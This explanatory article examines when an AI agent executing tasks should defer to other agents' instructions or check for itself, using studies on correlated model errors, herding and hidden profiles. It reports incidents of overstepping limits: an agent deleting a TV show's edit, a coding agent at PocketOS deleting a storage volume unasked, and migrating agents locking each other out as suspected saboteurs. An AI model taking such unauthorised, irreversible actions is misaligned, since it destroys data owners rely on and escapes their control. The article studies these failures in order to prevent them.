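# When an AI Agent Should Follow Other Agents' Instructions and When It Should Check for Itself

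## What choice does an executing agent face?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. It reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call until it judges the task finished. Developers now often put several agents on one job, so one agent may run a command because others told it to. Their instructions rest on claims that can be false even when all of those agents agree. Researchers have studied when such an agent should act on what other agents tell it and when it should check for itself, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026 that draw on much older theory about evidence and decisions.

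The executing agent takes the actions that change something outside the conversation. An instructing agent tells it what to do or what is true, and an adviser does the same but has no power to command it. The task state is the set of facts about the world that the task's success depends on. A check is an observation of the task state that does not come through the advisers, such as a query, a test run or a look at the file itself. Deference means acting on what others say without a check.

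Suppose an executing agent has access to a company's database. Three advisers tell it that a backup has finished and that it should delete the old table. The table is no longer needed if the backup exists, but otherwise it is the only copy of the data, and deletion is permanent. The agent could first check whether the backup exists by running a read-only query, which changes nothing in the database.

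A Swedish television production seems to have lost months of work in roughly this way. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) reports that an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a competition show, and that the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to recut the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed the loss on "the human factor". It is unclear what job the agent had on the server.

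### Who acts on whose word

In a planner-executor system, one model writes the plan and another carries it out, and the executor may know very little. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, VeriMAP. Its planner splits the job into subtasks, decides which subtasks feed into which, and writes pass criteria for each. The executors, which run on a cheaper model, receive their own subtask and the outputs of earlier subtasks, but never see the overall task. A verifier checks each output against the planner's criteria, and if an executor keeps failing (three attempts by default), the planner draws up a new plan.

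Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a similar division of labour on a far larger scale in an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes planners that explore the code and create tasks, and hundreds of workers that complete those tasks without considering the project as a whole. After each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

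An orchestrator creates subagents as it works, assigns them tasks and reads their results. OpenAI offers this as a beta feature for its GPT-6.2 models, among others. The orchestrator, called the root agent, runs at most three subagents at a time by default and writes the final answer from their findings. Every agent can call the same tools. The root and its subagents therefore rely on each other. A subagent edits a file because the root assigned the edit, and the root may later change something else because the subagent reported that the edit worked. OpenAI recommends using a single agent when several would compete to change the same resource, such as a shared file.

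An executing agent can know more about the task than the agents advising it. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Fusion-MoA, a system for in-car assistants in which one model holds the whole history of the task and makes every tool call. This model writes a memo at the start of a task, after every 16 cycles of tool use, and when the system detects repetition. The memo gives the model's next action, the observed facts behind it and whatever remains unresolved. Three specialist models, which have no tools, review the memo. The system discards any review that arrives after 120 seconds.

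On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the full system passed 78 and its executor alone passed 62. The advisers probably don't account for all of that gain. They gave substantive advice in only 20 of the 186 reviewed rounds, and in 12 of those they proposed a different step from the one in the memo. The executor took up part of the advice in two of those 12 rounds and kept its plan in the other ten. Writing the memo may have helped by itself, and each configuration was run only once, so some of the gain may be luck. Yan (2026), writing from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, supports a similar design in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that multi-agent systems currently work best when one agent does the writing and the others contribute intelligence.

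So "executor" can mean the agent that knows least about the job, as in VeriMAP, or the agent that knows most, as in Fusion-MoA. An argument for deference that is sound for one may be wrong for the other. The backup case resembles a panel, with three advisers and one agent working directly on the database, but it doesn't specify which of them knows more.

### What an instruction contains

The instruction "The backup has finished, so delete the old table" involves a directive, premises, and authority, each of which can fail separately. The directive is to delete the table. The premises are the claims about the task state that must be true for the directive to make sense. The advisers stated one premise, that the backup has finished, and left others unsaid, such as that nothing still reads from the old table and that the table the agent is about to delete is the old one. Authority is the standing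 to ask for the deletion.

Directives often go wrong because they are vague. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the lead agent in an early version of the company's Research feature gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents had no way to tell which part of the question was theirs, though none had a false belief about semiconductors. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

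Authority depends on the role of whoever is asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. When one instance of Claude acts as an orchestrator, directing other instances as subagents, it is a principal for them, much as a business or a user would be. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents send back as information, even an instruction such as "delete the old table", which would be a command if the orchestrator had sent it to them. In its March 2026 explanation of its own Model Spec, OpenAI likewise attached an authority level to every instruction, which matters most when instructions conflict.

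The agent can use a read-only query to check the advisers' premises. The query can show that a backup exists, and with a little more work the agent could also find out whether anything still reads from the table. Neither result shows that the advisers have the authority to order a deletion. The agent might check a list of permissions to see whether somebody granted them that authority, but checking cannot grant it. If the advisers are review agents that nobody empowered to delete data, they remain unauthorised even when the backup is perfect.

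The query also won't show what the owner wants. For example, an auditor may have asked to see the original table. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with the same limit. Researchers told three instances of the same model to migrate one Python program, giving each a different target language without mentioning the others. Each agent could inspect the server freely, but nothing there could show which language the owner preferred, because the owner had asked for all three. Many of the agents took the others for saboteurs and began to lock them out. In the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, agreed to a truce and asked for a human to intervene.

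### Four options

The executing agent can comply with the instruction, check before deciding, hold, or act on its own judgement. Holding means not acting for now, whether to wait, ask a question or pass the decision to a person. Acting on its own judgement means doing something other than what the advisers said, without checking or asking. The outcomes in the backup case are as follows.

| Option | The backup exists | The backup does not exist |
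|---|---|---|
| Comply | The table goes at once, as everyone intended | The only copy of the data goes |
| Check first | The table goes slightly later | The agent finds the gap, keeps the table and reports back |
| Hold | The work stalls until somebody answers | The data survives, and somebody may find the fault |
| Act on own judgement, e.g. start another backup unasked | Wasted time and storage, or interference with a good backup | A lucky rescue, or damage that nobody authorised |

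*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways planner-executor systems can fail: the agent departs from the plan, or it faithfully carries out a plan poorly suited to the task or environment. An obedient executor avoids only the first. The harm from wrongly complying depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If the executor drafts a document from a bad plan, someone can discard the draft and little is lost, but if it deletes a database table, the loss may be permanent.

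A check that turns out to be unnecessary wastes the time and resources it took to run. In the backup case that is very little. Elsewhere the check may be a test suite that takes an hour, or it may need access that the agent lacks, so the agent has to weigh what the check requires as well as the size of the possible loss. Sometimes no check is possible. Anthropic's researchers also built a setting in which an agent had to choose routes through a world it could not observe, using only the reports of four scouts, so it had to decide which scouts to believe.

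In the table above, holding saves the data, but it can also cause problems. If the company is deleting the old database table because the disk is filling up, a long enough wait may stop the live database from accepting new records. One agent's wait can also delay others. The lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature, as Anthropic described it, waited for a whole set of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent could block the entire system. In its constitution, Anthropic counts it as a fault when Claude "checks in or asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". Anthropic is just as unwilling to have Claude take an action that could cause severe or irreversible harm because somebody asked for it.

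The fourth option is easy to confuse with checking, since in both cases the agent doesn't take its advisers' word. The loss of a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 shows the difference. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it, though nobody had asked for a deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later account: "I guessed instead of verifying." A model's after-the-fact explanation of its conduct is weak evidence of what went on inside it, but this one fits the events, since the agent neither deferred to an adviser nor checked anything itself.

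The infrastructure made that guess far more damaging than it had to be. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway restored the data some days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but the PocketOS agent could not have counted on that when it acted.

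### Why defer, and why check

The best reason to defer is that the advisers may have more context. A VeriMAP executor doesn't know the overall task, so an instruction that looks odd to it may make sense to the planner. Anthropic compares a model taking instructions from a business customer to a new employee, who follows reasonable instructions without being given reasons. But it also says that the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it deserves, which matters a good deal for deletions.

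Deference also helps agents get work done. Before Cursor split its agents into planners and workers, it gave them equal status and let them coordinate among themselves. Lin writes that they became risk-averse, making small, safe changes and avoiding the hard problems. Separating the roles solved most of the coordination trouble, and workers that reopened every decision the planners made would presumably have brought some of it back. Deference saves money too. By Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) as an ordinary chat. If the executing agent redoes its advisers' work, the tokens spent on the advisers are wasted.

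However, the executing agent may be the only one in contact with the current state of the task. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) presents a system in which the planner works from records of earlier tasks, while the executor deals with the environment and reports back. The planner learns about the present only through the executor, and revises its plan if something unexpected turns up. At Cognition, Yan found that manager agents gave overly prescriptive orders, which backfired when they lacked deep knowledge of the code, and that agents wrongly assumed they shared information with their subagents. Yan also reports that when an acting agent consults a stronger model about a file neither has read, the stronger model tends to make up theories. It should instead tell the acting agent to read the file and ask again.

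The most useful advice that Yang and colleagues report was of this kind. After a lookup failed during a protein-assembly task, an adviser that had not identified the cause suggested printing the raw response. The executor did so, found an error in the structure of its query, and got the sequences it needed within two more calls.

How strong this argument is depends on the system. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for the robustness of planner-executor agents, the planner also observes the environment and can look again after each step, so the executor's only advantage is having looked more recently. OpenAI's subagents have the same tools as the root agent. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the root relies only partly on its subagents. Two subagents each look up one proposal, and the root looks up one of the two itself and uses that direct result to check the final comparison.

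Results from VeriMAP suggest that delegating without verification can reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran a planner-executor baseline with no verification on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and it got 57% right. The small model that served as its executor got 90% when it worked alone. The model could do the sums, so the losses came from dividing up the work and passing it along. Adding the planner's pass criteria, retries and replanning raised the figure to 94%. These criteria are a more limited safeguard than the backup query, however, because they compare the executor's output with what the planner expected. If the planner has misunderstood the situation, a wrong output can pass all of them.

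In the backup case, the argument for checking seems strong because the query takes little effort and the deletion can't be undone. The agreement of three advisers might still be a reason not to check, but its weight depends on how they got their information. Their agreement is useful evidence if each inspected the backup storage separately, but if all three read the same line in a log, they know no more than one of them would. Their messages to the executing agent could be identical in both cases.

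## How much is agreement among advisers worth as evidence?

The standard argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely.

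The majority view of three independent advisers can be more or less reliable than the view of one. If each is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and the executing agent would do better to listen to one adviser picked at random.

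### Three voices and one log

The theorem gives the accuracy of a majority before anyone has voted. In the backup case the votes are in, since all three advisers said "finished", and the agent needs the probability that they are right. Bayes' rule compares how likely those three messages would be if the backup had finished with how likely they would be if it hadn't. Suppose the agent starts from even odds, and each adviser reports correctly 80% of the time in either case. (The agent would have to learn that 80% from experience with the advisers.)

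| How the advisers got their information | Chance of three "finished" messages if the backup finished | Chance if it did not | Resulting probability that the backup finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each inspected the storage separately | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 98.5% (64 to 1) |
| All three repeat one log, itself right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% (4 to 1) |
| There is a 50% chance that they share the log | 0.656 | 0.104 | 86.3% (about 6 to 1) |

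An agent that deletes the table because three inspectors separately advised it to will destroy the only copy about once in 65 times. If the advisers are all repeating one log, it will do so once in five times, and adding more advisers who repeat that log would not lower the rate.

The likelihoods in the bottom row are averages of the two above them: 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656, and 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104. The result, 86.3%, is below the midpoint between 80% and 98.5% because unanimity is evidence of a shared log. Three separate inspectors would disagree among themselves 48% of the time, whereas advisers who repeat one log never disagree. Hearing three identical answers should raise the agent's probability of a shared log from 50% to 66%. Ten identical answers should raise it to 90%, which leaves the probability that the backup finished at only 82%, so ten unanimous answers are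 weaker evidence than three when the agent is unsure whether its advisers share a log.

### Counting sources

The strength of the evidence here depends on how many times the backup was separately checked. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) defines redundancy in general terms. A new report Z is redundant if it adds no information about the fact in question, Θ, to the earlier reports R, or in symbols I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. A report can be redundant even if it comes from a different agent and uses different words and a different argument.

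Bara also proves that an agent can't tell from the reports alone how much they are worth as evidence. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the odds are again even beforehand. The reported claim is 70% likely to be true if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5% likely if they are independent. The agent sees the same two messages in both cases, so any single probability it chooses will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

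Bara had copies of a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue. The figures in a memo differed somewhat from the true revenue, so all estimates based on the same memo shared its error. Bara then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and computed a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. It did so 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 40% with 16 estimates from the same memo and 26% with 32, because adding estimates narrowed the range without reducing the memo's error. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos and were pooled the same way, the range contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

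Rereading a source can still help, because averaging removes some of each reader's own slips, though not the memo's error. But Bara's copies tended to make the same slips. Averaging 32 readings reduced the variance of the error by about 18%, while independent slips could have reduced it by about 65%. The copies therefore shared errors from both the memo and the model that read it.

Bara tested a filter meant to detect copied reports by their wording. It grouped reports with similar rationales and counted each group once. Rewriting the rationales in more varied vocabulary added 1.4 groups on average, while going from one true source to four added 0.04. All these results come from one small model and invented memos, so the sizes may not carry over to other systems, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

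### Can a dependent voice add anything?

Philosophers have argued over whether additional advisers add any evidence at all when they aren't independent. Thomas Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and Adam Elga, who opposed him in a wider debate about disagreement, called much the same principle "completely uncontroversial". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, had used a version of it to argue that a novice shouldn't simply count the experts on each side.

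Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with an exam where Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked Beth's working first, his agreement adds support, because a checked answer is safer than an unchecked one. If he only made sure that Beth was generally reliable, his agreement still tells an outsider something about Beth. If he copied blindly, his opinion adds nothing. Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrationality, which makes him a worse judge than Beth, and sees no need for a separate rule about dependence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

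Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, since one of two equally good methods has failed on this chicken and nothing suggests which. The millions are rational and reliable, so Lackey's explanation doesn't apply, but their agreement still counts for no more than one person's judgment.

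This seems right, but it depends on the stipulation that nobody can misapply a method. Without that, a second strut-watcher would add a little evidence by confirming that the first had looked properly, as Lackey would expect. This is compatible with Barnett's own account, on which an opinion adds nothing when someone who knew the earlier opinions could have predicted it with certainty. If Chad would have refused to copy a bad answer, Chad's agreement with Beth was never certain, so it counts for something. Little is then left to dispute except whether to call Chad "dependent".

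An adviser's agreement adds evidence if it read the backup log itself and would have objected if the file size looked wrong, but not if it is only passing on another adviser's summary of the log. Three copies of one model that each read the log add less evidence than three independent advisers would, and the more often the copies would all overlook the same wrong file size, the less their agreement adds.

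### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even independent models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

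The backup question has only two answers, so any two advisers who are both wrong will agree. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence if they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a panel much like the three advisers. Its models, each right about 82% of the time, decided how prediction-market questions had turned out. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but the panel gained only about one percentage point over a single model. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human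 forecasters.

Unanimous panels are wrong more often than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

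effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. People also disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

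Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by now. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. No vote among those models could have got these problems right. Chen also shows that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise figures predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, instead of 5.2%. An agent that knows how often any two of its advisers err together may therefore still underestimate how often all of them do.

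Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. By Kohli's formula, thirty answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones if they come from one model, and about 1.7 if they come from thirty different models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of how well models interpret a teammate, three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on which Claude model was used.

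Anthropic saw the same uniformity in what agents choose to do. In an early version of an experiment on building a game, 30 agents running on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to make something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. There is no correct name for a branch, so the 18 agents' agreement must have come from what they had in common. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models, but still to behave more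 alike than people would.

### Which remedies reduce shared error?

The usual advice is to use different models. This lowers the correlation, mostly because the advisers are no longer copies of the same model. Choosing models from different developers adds less. The table also includes figures from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which measured errors with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These figures may not match what the models would write.

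| Change | Measured by | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From copies of one model to different models | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| From copies of one model to different models | Chen | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| From one model family to several | Chen, on a mix of easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| From one model family to several | Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
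| From one model family to several | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a substantial difference between model families on two chat benchmarks, so how much family matters probably depends on the task.

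A lower correlation may also do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced this from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula explains why the effect is so small. If two advisers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, then they both accept a false claim with probability

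p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two advisers each say "finished" 20% of the time when no backup exists. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will make this mistake about 10% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to about 8%, while halving each adviser's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to about 4%. An owner should therefore often choose a more accurate adviser over one whose errors are less correlated with the other adviser's.

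Voting results are consistent with this. Chen tested every possible trio from 15 models and found that a majority vote did worse on average than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. Among the small models, none of 4,928 mixed teams was significantly better than the best team made of copies of one model. On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Mixing models can still help in picking an answer from several candidates. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement across separately trained models can outperform a model trained to score reasoning steps, but it treats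 how much the models' errors differ as decisive.

Changing the prompt seems to do very little to increase the effective number of votes. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the label order and added randomness to the answers, and it stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) is more encouraging, since agents with varied personas gave less similar outputs and succeeded more often than agents with uniform ones. But it measured how similar the agents' outputs were, and agents can word things differently while making the same mistake.

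There is better evidence for giving the advisers different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model forecast the outcomes of 250 prediction-market questions. In one setup, every copy read all the documents. In the other, all three read the most relevant half, and each got a private share of the rest, which it could cite to the others during discussion. The score was the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The copies with private documents scored 0.165, and those with identical documents scored 0.182. Always predicting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.178, slightly better than the copies that read and discussed identical documents. Those copies' errors became almost perfectly correlated after one round of discussion, an example of how advisers who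 hear each other can converge on a mistake.

Private documents may not account for the whole gain. When Li and colleagues gave all the agents the same documents but let them exchange only reasons and citations, not probabilities, the score on these questions was also 0.165. On a second set of 231 questions, private documents still had a clear advantage, at 0.221 against 0.243. With Bara's result for separate memos, this makes giving agents different information the best-supported of the three remedies, though both experiments relied mainly on small models.

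There is little direct evidence on whether giving advisers different tools helps, but it should help to the extent that the tools reach different sources. In the backup case, one adviser could read the job's log, another could list the files in storage, and a third could restore a few rows and compare them with the table. A log that records success too early would mislead only the adviser who read it. Three tools that all query the same status field would be no better than one. Even separate sources can fail together, as Bara points out for sensors that are subject to the same disturbance. The log, the file list and the restored rows could all look right while the live table had no backup, if somebody had connected all three advisers to a test server's storage.

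## How do groups of AI advisers come to agree on something false?

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in the early 1970s for what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing alternatives. One of his main examples was the advisers who backed President Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

AI advisers can come to agree on something false through several separate failures, most of which require neither loyalty nor fear of a superior. Advisers may copy each other's answers, leave out facts that only one of them knows, assume that another adviser has checked, or talk until the dissenters give in. They can also agree on an error without communicating, because copies of one model make correlated errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces false consensus to both statistical dependence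 and learned conformity.

### Copying earlier answers

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of how sensible people can end up wrong by copying one another. In the backup case, the advisers would answer one after another. At the start, the backup is as likely to have finished as not. Each adviser has one piece of evidence, its private signal, which is right 80% of the time. It also hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. It then gives the answer more likely to be true, or flips a coin if both are equally likely.

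1. The first adviser has only its own signal, so it reports that.
2. The second adviser repeats the first answer if its own signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two cancel out and it flips a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both said "finished". The first answer is worth odds of 4 to 1. The second is worth only 1.5 to 1, because it may have been a coin flip, so together they give 6 to 1. If the third adviser's signal points the other way, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, which still favours "finished". The third adviser therefore says "finished" whatever it has seen.
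4. The fourth adviser knows that the third would have said "finished" anyway, so it learns nothing from the third answer and faces the same choice. So does everyone after it.

Economists call this an information cascade. The first two advisers both give the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and both give the wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In the other 16% of cases, they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the process starts again with the next adviser. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%, however many advisers join. A majority of 101 advisers who answered separately would almost never be wrong.

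Every adviser in the model behaves sensibly. The third adviser is more likely to be right if it goes along with the others, but its answer then adds no evidence for anyone else, so it is redundant in Bara's sense. This makes a cascade fragile, because a hundred identical answers may rest on two signals. If one adviser reports that it listed the files and found no backup, and its listing is as reliable as any other signal, the odds fall from 6 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. The next adviser with a contrary signal would then disagree with the group.

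Advisers can also get stuck on a false answer even when they keep receiving new evidence. *Rational groupthink* analyses agents who repeatedly get private signals and watch each other's actions. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size learns more slowly than four agents who can see each other's signals. The agents who see only actions ignore their own evidence and choose the same action for long periods.

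*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models herd in this way. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new version had 168,480 agents, divided into populations that each ran on one of 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them.

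For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. Another 5,760, in eight separate "worlds" of 720, saw a running count of recommendations, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. A further eight worlds had strong influence, meaning that the list of titles was also sorted by that count. The main measure was how far the recommendations in an influenced world diverged from the independent ones:

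divergence = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in the influenced world and q(i) is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under weak influence, other models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Under strong influence, they diverged 3.2 times as far. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B's divergence was more than eight times as large as that figure. Models with higher general capability scores also diverged less, so the best current models, which are newer than any of these, may herd less.

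For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. People partly corrected the effect of early choices. In 15 of 16 human worlds, popularity matched independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models, even those that herded less, did not reliably correct themselves. Their changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence.

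The comparison with people is rough because the people in Music Lab listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics. Song recommendations also have no correct answer. The experiment shows that agents moved away from what they would have chosen alone, but this is an error only if their independent choices were better.

A group can settle on something its members individually disfavour. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations converged on the word their members liked less. Larger populations had more predictable outcomes, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. An owner who has tested a group of three advisers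 therefore can't assume that a group of thirty will settle on the same answer.

### Sharing evidence and still going wrong

The advisers in the 1992 model go wrong because they pass on conclusions without evidence. Gao and Bai (2025) removed that problem in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* and still got a false consensus. Ten simulated managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. In one condition, each manager learned only from its own hires. In the other, every manager saw all the choices and results.

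When one group of candidates was the best, sharing results raised total successes by 2.1% for ideal Bayesian learners, 4.75% for agents running on GPT-4o and 17% for human participants. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing did not increase successes, but the managers still came to favour a few groups. GPT-4o managers who shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while those who worked alone made 5 to 15% from each.

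This happens because the results determine which evidence the managers collect next. If one group does well early on by chance, every manager sees it and hires from that group again, so nobody finds out that the other groups are just as good. Managers who work alone have different runs of luck, so they err toward different groups. Encouraging exploration reduced the concentration of hiring but didn't remove it. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern.

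This did not hurt the managers, because the group they preferred was as good as any other, but it hurt the candidates they ignored. Agents that repair servers could make the same mistake. If the first few restarts happened to clear a fault, every agent that saw the results might recommend restarts, and none would try the alternatives. They would agree because they shared a large body of evidence, nearly all of it about restarts.

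### Facts that only one adviser knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied what happens when the facts that favour the best option are scattered across a group, a problem researchers call a hidden profile. Suppose four advisers are deciding whether to delete the old table. All of them know three facts in favour: the log records a finished backup, the disk is nearly full, and the new table has worked for a week. Each also knows one fact against deletion that the others don't. The backup file is oddly small, a monthly report still reads the old table, nobody has tested a restore, and an auditor has asked for the data.

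If the seven facts count equally, the case against deletion is stronger, four to three. But each adviser knows all three facts for deletion but only one against, so all four would vote to delete.

Discussion could solve this, but the facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each adviser mentions each fact it knows with probability q, a fact that n advisers know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.3, each common fact comes up 76% of the time and each private fact 30% of the time. On average the advisers would then mention 2.3 facts for deletion and 1.2 against, even though none of them is biased or hiding anything.

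Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed two options in matters such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, and only 17 to 36% of the time with the other models. Random voting would produce such a majority 31% of the time, since a two-two tie doesn't count. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

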